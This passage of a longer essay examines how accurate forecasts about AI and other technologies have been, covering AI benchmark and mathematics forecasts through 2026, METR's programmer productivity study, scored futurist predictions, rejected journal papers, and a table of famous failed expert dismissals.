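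Better language models were behind all four results, so the superforecasters' forecasts were more like one large mistake than four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent. The same people expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so the mistake didn't come from a general habit of pessimism about technology.

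People who expected AI to advance quickly were also unsure about the Olympiad. In early 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano put it at 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought a gold medal was unlikely.

Forecasts made closer to the event were much more accurate. In March 2025, the median answer on the public forecasting site Metaculus to *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. In late November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and that reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems.

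Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 self-selected people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Most had less than five years' experience in AI, or none, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Cybench uses problems from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests simple office tasks on a computer.

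| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

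The first two starting figures were soon out of date, because OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench while the survey was still open. Even so, the forecasts of test scores were good. The group's biggest mistake was to underestimate the companies' revenue by nearly half, even though it expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Those who expected such a transformation before 2030 forecast no better than those who expected it later, so a good one-year forecast is weak evidence about whose long-term view is right.

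Forecasts for 2026 have tended to be too low. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular survey of more than 300 specialists, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about AI's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The longest at 80% reliability was then 1.5 hours. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median specialist expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reports that the newsletter's January forecast of the time horizon for the whole year seemed clearly too low by early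 March.

Forecasters have even underestimated how well AI can forecast. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026 the institute no longer found a statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. Cowen's prediction therefore seems to have been much closer, though the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

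### The developers who thought they were faster

A model can do well on tests without saving anyone time. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large software projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, most of which would take an hour or two, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Specialists in economics and machine learning expected a reduction of nearly 40%.

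The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had to write instructions, wait for the answers, and check and correct code that was rarely usable as it stood. After finishing, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Any survey that asks people to estimate how much time AI saves them could be wrong in the same way.

The result applied to sixteen people using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and METR's margin of error ran from 2% slower to 39% slower. Later in 2025, METR began a larger study with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newcomers an estimated 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect.

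METR thought the real improvement was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to join a study that would make them do half the work without AI, and others had withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for. In February 2026 it concluded that it needed a different kind of experiment. The forecasters of early 2025 had been too optimistic about the tools of the time, but sceptics who still quoted the 19% figure a year later were relying on an old measurement of a fast-changing technology.

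### Mathematics in 2026

When Epoch AI introduced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest ones, thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, though Tao's remark was about the hardest problems.

Models were also solving problems that nobody had solved before. In February 2026 mathematicians gave AI systems a week to answer ten research questions unlikely to be in their training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

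The Millennium Prize Problems are much harder. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of the seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving another, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". In June 2025 the institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

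LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) quotes both men and gives forecasts that 277 specialists made that summer. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Specialists who gave low figures often argued that the problems needed deep new ideas that current AI couldn't produce, while those who gave high ones pointed out that anyone can check a proof, so a model can learn from its mistakes.

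On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reported that the company had used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. Hassabis's predicted date was off by about two months, though the solution came from another company. The president of the Clay institute had set no deadline, but most people would take "very far away" to mean longer than fifteen months.

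However, no AI solution counts yet under the rules of the LEAP question. The Clay institute recognises a solution only two years after publication, so a result from 2026 can't count before 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who noticed this, put the chance at 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. His 2% forecast will score very well even though a solution appeared well before the deadline. Some of the specialists may also have been forecasting when the institute would recognise a solution rather than when AI would find one.

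On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written themselves. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

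Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many people on the site don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Claude didn't expect it either, and when asked, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the proof a huge surprise even after everything else that year.

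Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for. At least for mathematics, this is a good answer to a sceptic who might have dismissed the earlier results because AI had solved problems that happened to suit it.

The surprise soon made some forecasts more optimistic. On one betting market, the implied chance of someone settling P versus NP (another Millennium problem) before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the rise to more than 50% was an overreaction.

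### Named critics and named enthusiasts

Marcus's record is mixed. In 2022 he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The deadline is three years away, but he will probably be wrong about this one, unless he can defend it by insisting on the word "arbitrary". His prediction that AI would not be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looks much safer.

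In the spring of 2025 Marcus reviewed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he said the chance of reliable agents that "truly advance AI research" by the end of that year was small, which was roughly right. He thought it much more likely that such agents would remain demonstrations, "still being debugged", for years. That claim did badly, because within eighteen months OpenAI was using thousands of agents to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Agents do still make serious mistakes.

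In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In the autumn he said that the first part had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. The 90% prediction was wrong for programmers in general and, like Hinton's remark, nearly right only in the most favourable setting.

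After the Riemann proof, critics mostly questioned the value of AI's achievements rather than its abilities. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it had needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and didn't mean that AI could match people in general. Alpöge's account partly supports this. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards it, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

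De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that this one doesn't. They have a point about its usefulness to mathematicians, since nobody can read 250,000 pages. But it did establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Simon's 1957 forecast was not about whether people would enjoy reading the proof.

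### Scott Aaronson's account of being wrong

In a recorded conversation in 2009, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it could plausibly take thousands of years. Critics dug up the remark in 2023. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admitted that he should have considered more seriously that AI might start to change civilisation within a decade or so.

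Aaronson also said in his defence that hardly any AI specialists had foreseen what neural networks would do after 2012. Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, but most of the progress came from making networks larger. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, did foresee rapid progress, but he gave dates so precise that Aaronson doubted he had a sound method. Once Aaronson saw the evidence, around the time of the pandemic, he changed his mind and took a job at OpenAI working on safety.

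Several specialists replied to the post with similar admissions. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote that in 2010 the theory suggested such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". He now thinks the field overestimated how well it understood learning. Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, said he found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic but had come to trust them more than his own, because so many had come true.

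Aaronson says he had demanded evidence from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay much the same. He had described his uncertainty as being "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know even roughly how many zeros the number of years would have. Taken literally, that should have worried him more, because if the wait is equally likely to be 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000, there is a 25% chance that it ends within a decade and a 50% chance that it ends within a century. He talked about thousands of years, although a wait that long has only a 25% chance under the same assumption.

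His lesson has limits. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, because little changed on most questions. They also failed to beat a rule that continued the existing trend. AI test scores had been rising for years, so continuing the trend was the more sensible starting point for forecasting AI.

Aaronson has been more careful since. In September 2025 he said that AI had helped him with a proof but that "right now" it almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). About a year later OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove. By his 2025 standard, the paper was probably correct but not yet good. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz as finding it so badly written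 that it was "impossible to read it without AI help".

At a dinner on 19 November 2026, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke the next morning to news of the proof (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP and VNP are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Whether they differ was a central problem in Aaronson's own field and is an algebraic relative of P versus NP.

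### Which claims were wrong, and in which direction

Until about 1990, when enthusiasts put dates on their forecasts, the dates were mostly too early, even for games. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon forecast, and Levy won his bet. Since about 2012, forecasts about games, exams and proofs have more often been too late, including many by people who were building the systems or expected AI to advance quickly. The errors were largest in forecasts that looked several years ahead. Forecasts for the year ahead were often close, though in 2026 results overtook even some of those within months.

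Claims that AI would replace workers or take over driving have mostly been too early. Hinton, Brin, Musk and Amodei all knew a great deal about the technology, but their forecasts also depended on conditions in hospitals, on streets and in ordinary software companies. The main exception is revenue. Customers can pay for a tool long before it replaces anyone, and revenue grew much faster than even optimists expected.

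Marcus gave part of the explanation in 2025, when he pointed out that computers can generate endless mathematics and programming problems and check the answers automatically. A model can therefore practise millions of times and learn from each mistake. Nobody can do this for a war or a trade policy, and a driverless car that learned only from its crashes would be intolerable. He argued from this that progress would be patchy, and it has been. The same point should also have led sceptics to expect very rapid progress in mathematics.

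The tournament questions were mostly about tests with clear scores, where progress has been fastest, so the results can't show how far this pattern extends. Far fewer people have made dated, scored forecasts about how quickly AI would change hospitals, schools or government offices.

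## How often confident dismissals are wrong

Nobody has measured how often expert dismissals turn out to be wrong. Apart from the results of the AI forecasting tournaments, most of what people know about dismissals comes from collections of famous mistakes. A typical one is *The Experts Speak* (1984), a book of nearly 400 pages by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky.

A collection of mistaken dismissals, however long, can't show how often experts' dismissals are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that proved right. A thousand mistakes would be a terrible record if experts had dismissed 1,200 technologies, but an excellent one if they had dismissed 100,000.

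Many dismissals leave no record, because experts usually don't answer hopeless proposals that arrive in the post. The NASA engineers who received about one exotic propulsion idea every working day must have turned down hundreds that nobody has heard of.

Adding well-known correct dismissals, such as those of cold fusion and the EmDrive, doesn't solve the problem. People remember these cases because the claims attracted much more money or publicity than most failed proposals do.

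### Quotations that nobody said

Collections of failed dismissals also contain invented ones. In autumn 1985, the TRW Corporation ran full-page magazine advertisements showing six people who had supposedly made bad predictions. The advertisements attributed an invented quotation, "Everything that can be invented has been invented," to Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office in 1899. They also included Robert Millikan, who really had dismissed atomic energy.

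In *A Patently False Patent Myth*, Sass (1989), a retired librarian, describes trying to find the source of the Duell quotation. Sass wrote to TRW, whose advertising manager named two books. One, *The Experts Speak*, cited the other as its source, a 1981 book by Chris Morgan and David Langford that gave no source.

In his real report for 1899, Duell asks Congress to help improve the patent system and shows that patents rose from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899. Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* quotes Duell as saying in 1902 that all earlier inventions would "appear totally insignificant" beside those of the new century.

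In an older version of the story, a patent official resigns because there is nothing left to invent. Eber Jeffery investigated it in 1940 and found no such official, but he did find that an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, had told Congress in 1843 that the progress of invention seemed "to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Ellsworth was exaggerating for effect, and the same report lists fields in which he expected more patents. O'Toole (2023) reports in *Anecdote Origin* that many researchers have looked into the tale and none has found significant evidence for it.

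The other famous example, "I think there is a world market for about five computers", is usually attributed to Thomas J. Watson Sr., the head of IBM, and dated to 1943. Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, was trying to trace a version in which the speaker is Watson's son, Thomas Jr. A version quoted in Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) dates the remark to 1958.

The number probably comes from IBM's stockholders' meeting in April 1953, where the younger Watson described higher demand than IBM had expected for a single model, the IBM 701. The company had shown its plans to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. History of Computer Communications adds that customers still wanted the machine after IBM had to double the monthly rent.

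Some real estimates from the time were very low. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought it "very possible" that one computer would be enough for the whole country. According to the IT History Society's summary of their study, Schnaars and Carvalho found that computer forecasts were pessimistic in the 1940s, "wildly optimistic" in the 1950s and realistic from 1958. Someone collecting only failed dismissals would find many from the 1940s but miss the overoptimistic forecasts of the 1950s.

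False quotations make experts look worse than they were, because nobody has much reason to invent a dismissal that proved right. Writers have also exaggerated the confidence of real dismissals, including George Melville's warning about prophecies of flight.

### Why most successes can have been dismissed while most dismissals are right

Suppose inventors make 1,000 proposals, of which 20 would work. Experts dismiss 95% of the proposals that would fail and half of those that would work. These numbers are invented.

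The experts dismiss 931 of the 980 duds and 10 of the 20 winners, or 941 proposals in all. A historian who studied the 20 winners would find that experts had dismissed half of them, but only 10 of the 941 dismissed proposals, or about 1%, would work. Someone deciding whether to believe a new dismissal needs the second kind of figure, the chance that a technology will work given that experts dismissed it.

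Bayes' theorem connects the two. If W means that a proposal works and D that experts dismiss it, then

P(W given D) = P(D given W) × P(W) / P(D)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.941, or about 0.011.

These experts are right in 99% of their dismissals, but that is weak evidence of good judgment, because 98% of the proposals were duds and someone who dismissed them all without reading them would be right 98% of the time. The proposals they didn't dismiss are better evidence of their skill. Of these 59 proposals, 10 work, so an investor who backed only those 59 would succeed about one time in six instead of one in fifty.

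The table shows what happens when the invented numbers change.

| Winners per 1,000 proposals | Share of duds dismissed | Share of winners dismissed | Dismissed winners | All dismissed | Share of dismissed proposals that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 50% | 10 | 941 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 95% | 10% | 2 | 933 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 18 | 949 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
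| 200 | 95% | 50% | 100 | 860 | 11.6% |
| 500 | 95% | 50% | 250 | 725 | 34.5% |

When winners are this rare, even experts who dismiss 90% of them are wrong in fewer than 2% of their dismissals. When half of the proposals would work, experts who are much better at recognising winners are wrong in more than a third of their dismissals. The share of dismissals that are wrong can therefore depend more on how many of the proposals would work than on how well the experts judge them.

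Experts' dismissals give no information if they dismiss winners and duds equally often, as in the fourth row. In that case, 2% of the proposals they dismiss work, the same share as among all proposals. Experts could do even worse if novelty put them off and the best ideas were also the strangest.

A 1% chance of success isn't always a reason to give up. Trying all 941 dismissed proposals at $1 million each would pay if the ten winners were worth more than about $94 million each on average, even though the experts would have been right about the other 931.

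### Scored lists of technology forecasts

Researchers have scored several large sets of old predictions about technology. Almost all of the predictions say that something will happen, so the studies mainly measure the mistakes of enthusiasts. But they also show how often a hypothetical critic who rejected every prediction would have been wrong, since the critic would have been wrong whenever the forecaster was right.

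In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists rate the predictions on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A prediction passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", defined as a good prediction of something that had happened.

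About 45 of the 100 predictions were judged correct. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than about half in other fields. Albright suggests this was because the costs of computing and communications were already falling steadily in 1967.

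A critic who rejected all 100 predictions on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list would have been wrong on 45% of them, and on about 80% of those about computers and communications. The predictions were about timing, so some that failed, such as human hibernation, may still come true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they thought of the list, so it is hard to tell how difficult the predictions were. Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of them. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident.

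*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year. The margin allowed was 30% of the time between the forecast and that year, so a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1994 and 2006. About 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, compared with only 14% of longer-range forecasts.

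The 86% of long-range forecasts that missed include inventions that arrived earlier than predicted, as well as those that came late or never. Forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, so a critic whose standard reply was "It will take longer than that" would generally have done no better than one who said "It will come sooner."

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher success rate. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, with a few about 2025, from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the statements within their expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 assessments. The average score was 0.76. Statements about information, such as those on sensors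 and computer networks, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as vehicles and weapons averaged 0.65.

The imaginary critic would have been wrong about three-quarters of these predictions. But Kott and Perconti set an easier test than Fye and colleagues. A technology passed if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, had put it on sale or was using it even experimentally, and it could arrive early. A critic who had called a weapon too expensive to be useful could still have been right. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". Seven years later, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) still put the accuracy at 76% or better.

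### The few scored predictions that something would not happen

Only about five of the 81 military statements are negative, and all of them come from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. They include predictions that battery-driven battlefield vehicles wouldn't be available and that networks wouldn't have the capacity to distribute images there. The second was clearly wrong, since soldiers now watch live video from drones. About five predictions by one person are far too few to estimate how often experts in general are wrong when they dismiss a technology.

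Kott and Perconti describe a better-balanced study, by Parente and Anderson-Parente. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Anywhere from none to all of the five mistakes could have been among the negative predictions, so the error rate for those could be anywhere from 0% to 56%. A careful group exercise is also very different from an eminent scientist's remark to reporters.

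According to the software engineer Dan Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 public bets out of 23, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. He nearly lost a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, as Britain left one month after the deadline. He also chose which bets to accept, and many had nothing to do with technology. His record shows that a sceptic who waits for an unreasonable claim can do very well, but it is weak evidence about sceptics who comment on whatever a journalist asks them about.

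Negative predictions can also be very easy to get right. One of the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein's successful forecasts was that nobody would travel through time. A physicist who dismissed a hundred perpetual-motion machines would have an almost perfect record, but that record wouldn't help anyone decide whether to believe them about rockets.

### Why the scores vary so much

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he chose them because he remembered people calling them the "Big Three" of science fiction. This reduced selection bias, because they were famous for entertaining people rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction.

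The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Many had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. A prediction counted as "difficult" if it went beyond the trends of its time or was unusually detailed. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct among difficult predictions |
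|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Someone who dismissed all of these predictions would have been wrong about 44% of the time. Karnofsky thinks Asimov did impressively, Clarke fairly well and Heinlein badly. For example, Asimov said in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. Karnofsky was less impressed by many of Clarke's successes because in those cases Clarke had predicted that progress wouldn't be too exciting.

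The scoring involved a lot of judgement. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the first person orbited the Earth in 1961. A reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that Arb had marked the prediction as incorrect.

Luu was much less impressed by futurists. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, so again he didn't choose them for their results. Most had made predictions that were too vague, too few or too distant to score. Of the three he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames a shallow knowledge of the subjects, a habit of applying one or two big ideas to everything, and a failure to learn from mistakes. People he remembered as good forecasters did better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, but Luu admits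 that choosing them from memory could have biased the result.

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were right. An article repeating this claim cited a list on Wikipedia, and Luu scored the predictions on that list at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other projects that scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of those for 2009 were true or weakly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019 were. A critic who dismissed everything Kurzweil predicted could therefore have been wrong anywhere from 7% to 86% of the time, depending on which predictions were scored and who scored them.

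Luu also shows how a forecaster with a poor record can look good. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to talk about, and few people will check the other 480. Collections of failed dismissals are selective in the same way, except that the compiler picks examples to make the experts look bad.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of how accurate forecasts for ten or more years ahead tend to be, and concluded that they taught him little. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody kept the necessary figures. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and often nobody planned to check their answers, so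 they had little reason to be careful. There was also usually no simple method, such as extending the existing trend, to compare the forecasts with.

Expert dismissals are even harder to score on most of these points than Kahn and Wiener's predictions, which were at least in a numbered list with a date at the top. Lord Kelvin on aeroplanes and Vannevar Bush on missiles left it unclear what would prove them wrong.

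### What happened to rejected papers

Scientific journals offer a way round selection bias, because they keep records of what they reject. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero used 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, which *In This Issue* (2015) identifies as the Annals of Internal Medicine, The BMJ and The Lancet. They followed both rejected and accepted papers, and used later citations as a measure of quality. This let them count two kinds of mistake: rejecting a paper that became influential and accepting one that didn't.

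The editors were generally good at keeping out weak papers and publishing solid ones, but they missed the biggest successes. Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014) quotes Siler as saying that "the top 14 papers had all been rejected, one of them twice". Editors had turned down 12 of the 14 without sending them to reviewers, a decision known as desk rejection.

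Those 12 papers were only about 1.6% of the 772 manuscripts that at least one of the journals had desk-rejected, though a list of the 12 alone would make the editors look incompetent. This closely resembles the invented example, in which experts dismissed half of the winners but only 1% of the proposals they dismissed worked.

Despite their low error rate, there is no sign that the editors were better than chance at picking out the most influential papers, though they were at judging ordinary ones. The top 14 made up about 1.4% of all the manuscripts and almost the same share of the desk rejections. If someone had picked 14 manuscripts at random, there would have been about a one in three chance that 12 or more had been desk-rejected.

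Other journals' records also suggest that rejection is a useful signal on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected papers received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that later published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers rejected by editors at the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation and later published by other journals averaged about 14 citations, against 34 for the journal's own papers. But *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) reports that when several editors of one journal separately screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly.

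Rejecting a medical paper is also different from dismissing a technology. An editor may think a paper is sound but belongs in a specialist journal. A paper can also collect citations because it is controversial or describes a useful method. Rejected authors can submit their work elsewhere, and Bloom (2014) notes in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that Siler and his colleagues compared accepted papers with rejected ones that were eventually published. But *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed 331 rejected papers and found that 88 had not appeared anywhere else.

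Nobody will ever know whether one of those 88 would have been a great success. A dismissed technology can disappear in the same way, and another funder is usually harder to find than another journal. The share of dismissed technologies that later worked leaves out any that would have worked if someone had funded them, so it may underestimate how often the critics were wrong.

### Newer studies, and whether there is a rate

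Recent research on technology forecasting has begun to count failures more carefully. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) criticises an earlier method for checking its results against prize-winning discoveries instead of all candidates. Judging experts only by the technologies that succeeded has the same fault. The paper proposes sealing predictions and judging them later.

It also describes a 2020 study that followed about 100,000 groups of related scientific papers to see whether their growth could be predicted three years ahead. The study scored its forecasts by dividing the number of correctly predicted successes by the total of correctly predicted successes, false alarms and missed successes. A forecaster can't score well by predicting success for everything or for nothing. The forecasts passed the 25% target in six of nine fields.

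*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests statistical models that predict whether the best performance of a technology will improve in a given year. Each model made 2,393 predictions for the years 2005 to 2023, including years in which nothing improved. Adding information about the products on sale made the forecasts worse in most years, and the resulting high-probability predictions were overconfident. Nobody has done a comparable test of human critics, which would require recording and dating their dismissals as they made them and following all of the technologies.

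The evidence doesn't support any particular error rate for expert dismissals. The 45% and 76% from the scored lists are the error rates of an imaginary critic who rejected every prediction that enthusiasts had chosen as likely. A real critic with any skill would reject the bad predictions more often than the good ones, and so be wrong less often. The 1.6% from the medical journals is a real error rate, but it concerns editors choosing what to print, and only the top 14 papers were counted as mistakes.

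The figures differ so much because the share of dismissals that are wrong depends on how many of the proposals would work. The invented experts, who dismissed 95% of duds and half of winners, were wrong in about 1% of their dismissals when 2% of the proposals would work. Given Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 45% came true, they would have been wrong in about 30%. If 76% of the proposals would work, roughly the share of the military forecasts that came true, they would have been wrong in about 63%.

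Any count would also depend on its date. In 1902, Joseph Le Conte's claim that no true flying machine could exist would still have counted as correct, 14 years after he made it. Once a claim that something will never happen is proved wrong, it stays wrong, so the number of errors in any set of such claims can rise over time but not fall.

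## What separates the failed dismissals from the sound ones

To judge a particular dismissal, a reader has to look at its argument, because even an accurate error rate for expert dismissals would not show whether that one was right. The table covers eleven dismissals that failed, two that are hard to score (Bush's and Lighthill's) and three that have held up so far. The earliest comes from William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office. While Thomas Edison was working on the light bulb, Preece called the idea of dividing electric light among many lamps an "absolute ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp, as Clarke recounts in *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962).

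| Speaker, year and field | What they denied | Argument | Flaw | Years until a working demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preece, 1879, electrical engineering | Electric light shared among many small lamps | Each lamp would be very dim | True only of lamps with low resistance | About 1 |
| Le Conte, 1888, geology | A machine that could fly with a person | No flying animal weighs much over 50 pounds | Applied animals' limit to machines | 15 |
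| Newcomb, 1901, astronomy | The same, with known materials | Weight grows faster than wing area | Left out speed | 2 |
| New York Times, October 1903 | An aeroplane within a million years | Langley's had failed, and birds took ages to evolve | Judged every machine by one | 10 weeks |
| New York Times, 1920 | A rocket speeding up in space | It would have nothing to push against | Misunderstood recoil | Already shown in a tank; 39 to the first object to hit the Moon |
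| Bickerton, 1926, astronomy | Sending anything to the Moon | Fuel can't lift its own weight out of Earth's gravity | The fuel doesn't have to go | 33 |
| Rutherford, 1933, nuclear physics | Power from the atom | Nearly all the particles miss | Did not cover fission, then unknown | 9 |
| Campbell, 1941, astronomy | A Moon flight within about a century | A million tons of rocket per pound | Assumed a wasteful flight | 28 |
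| Cherwell, 1943, physics | A German long-range rocket | Solid fuel would make it enormous | The Germans used liquid fuel | Already flown |
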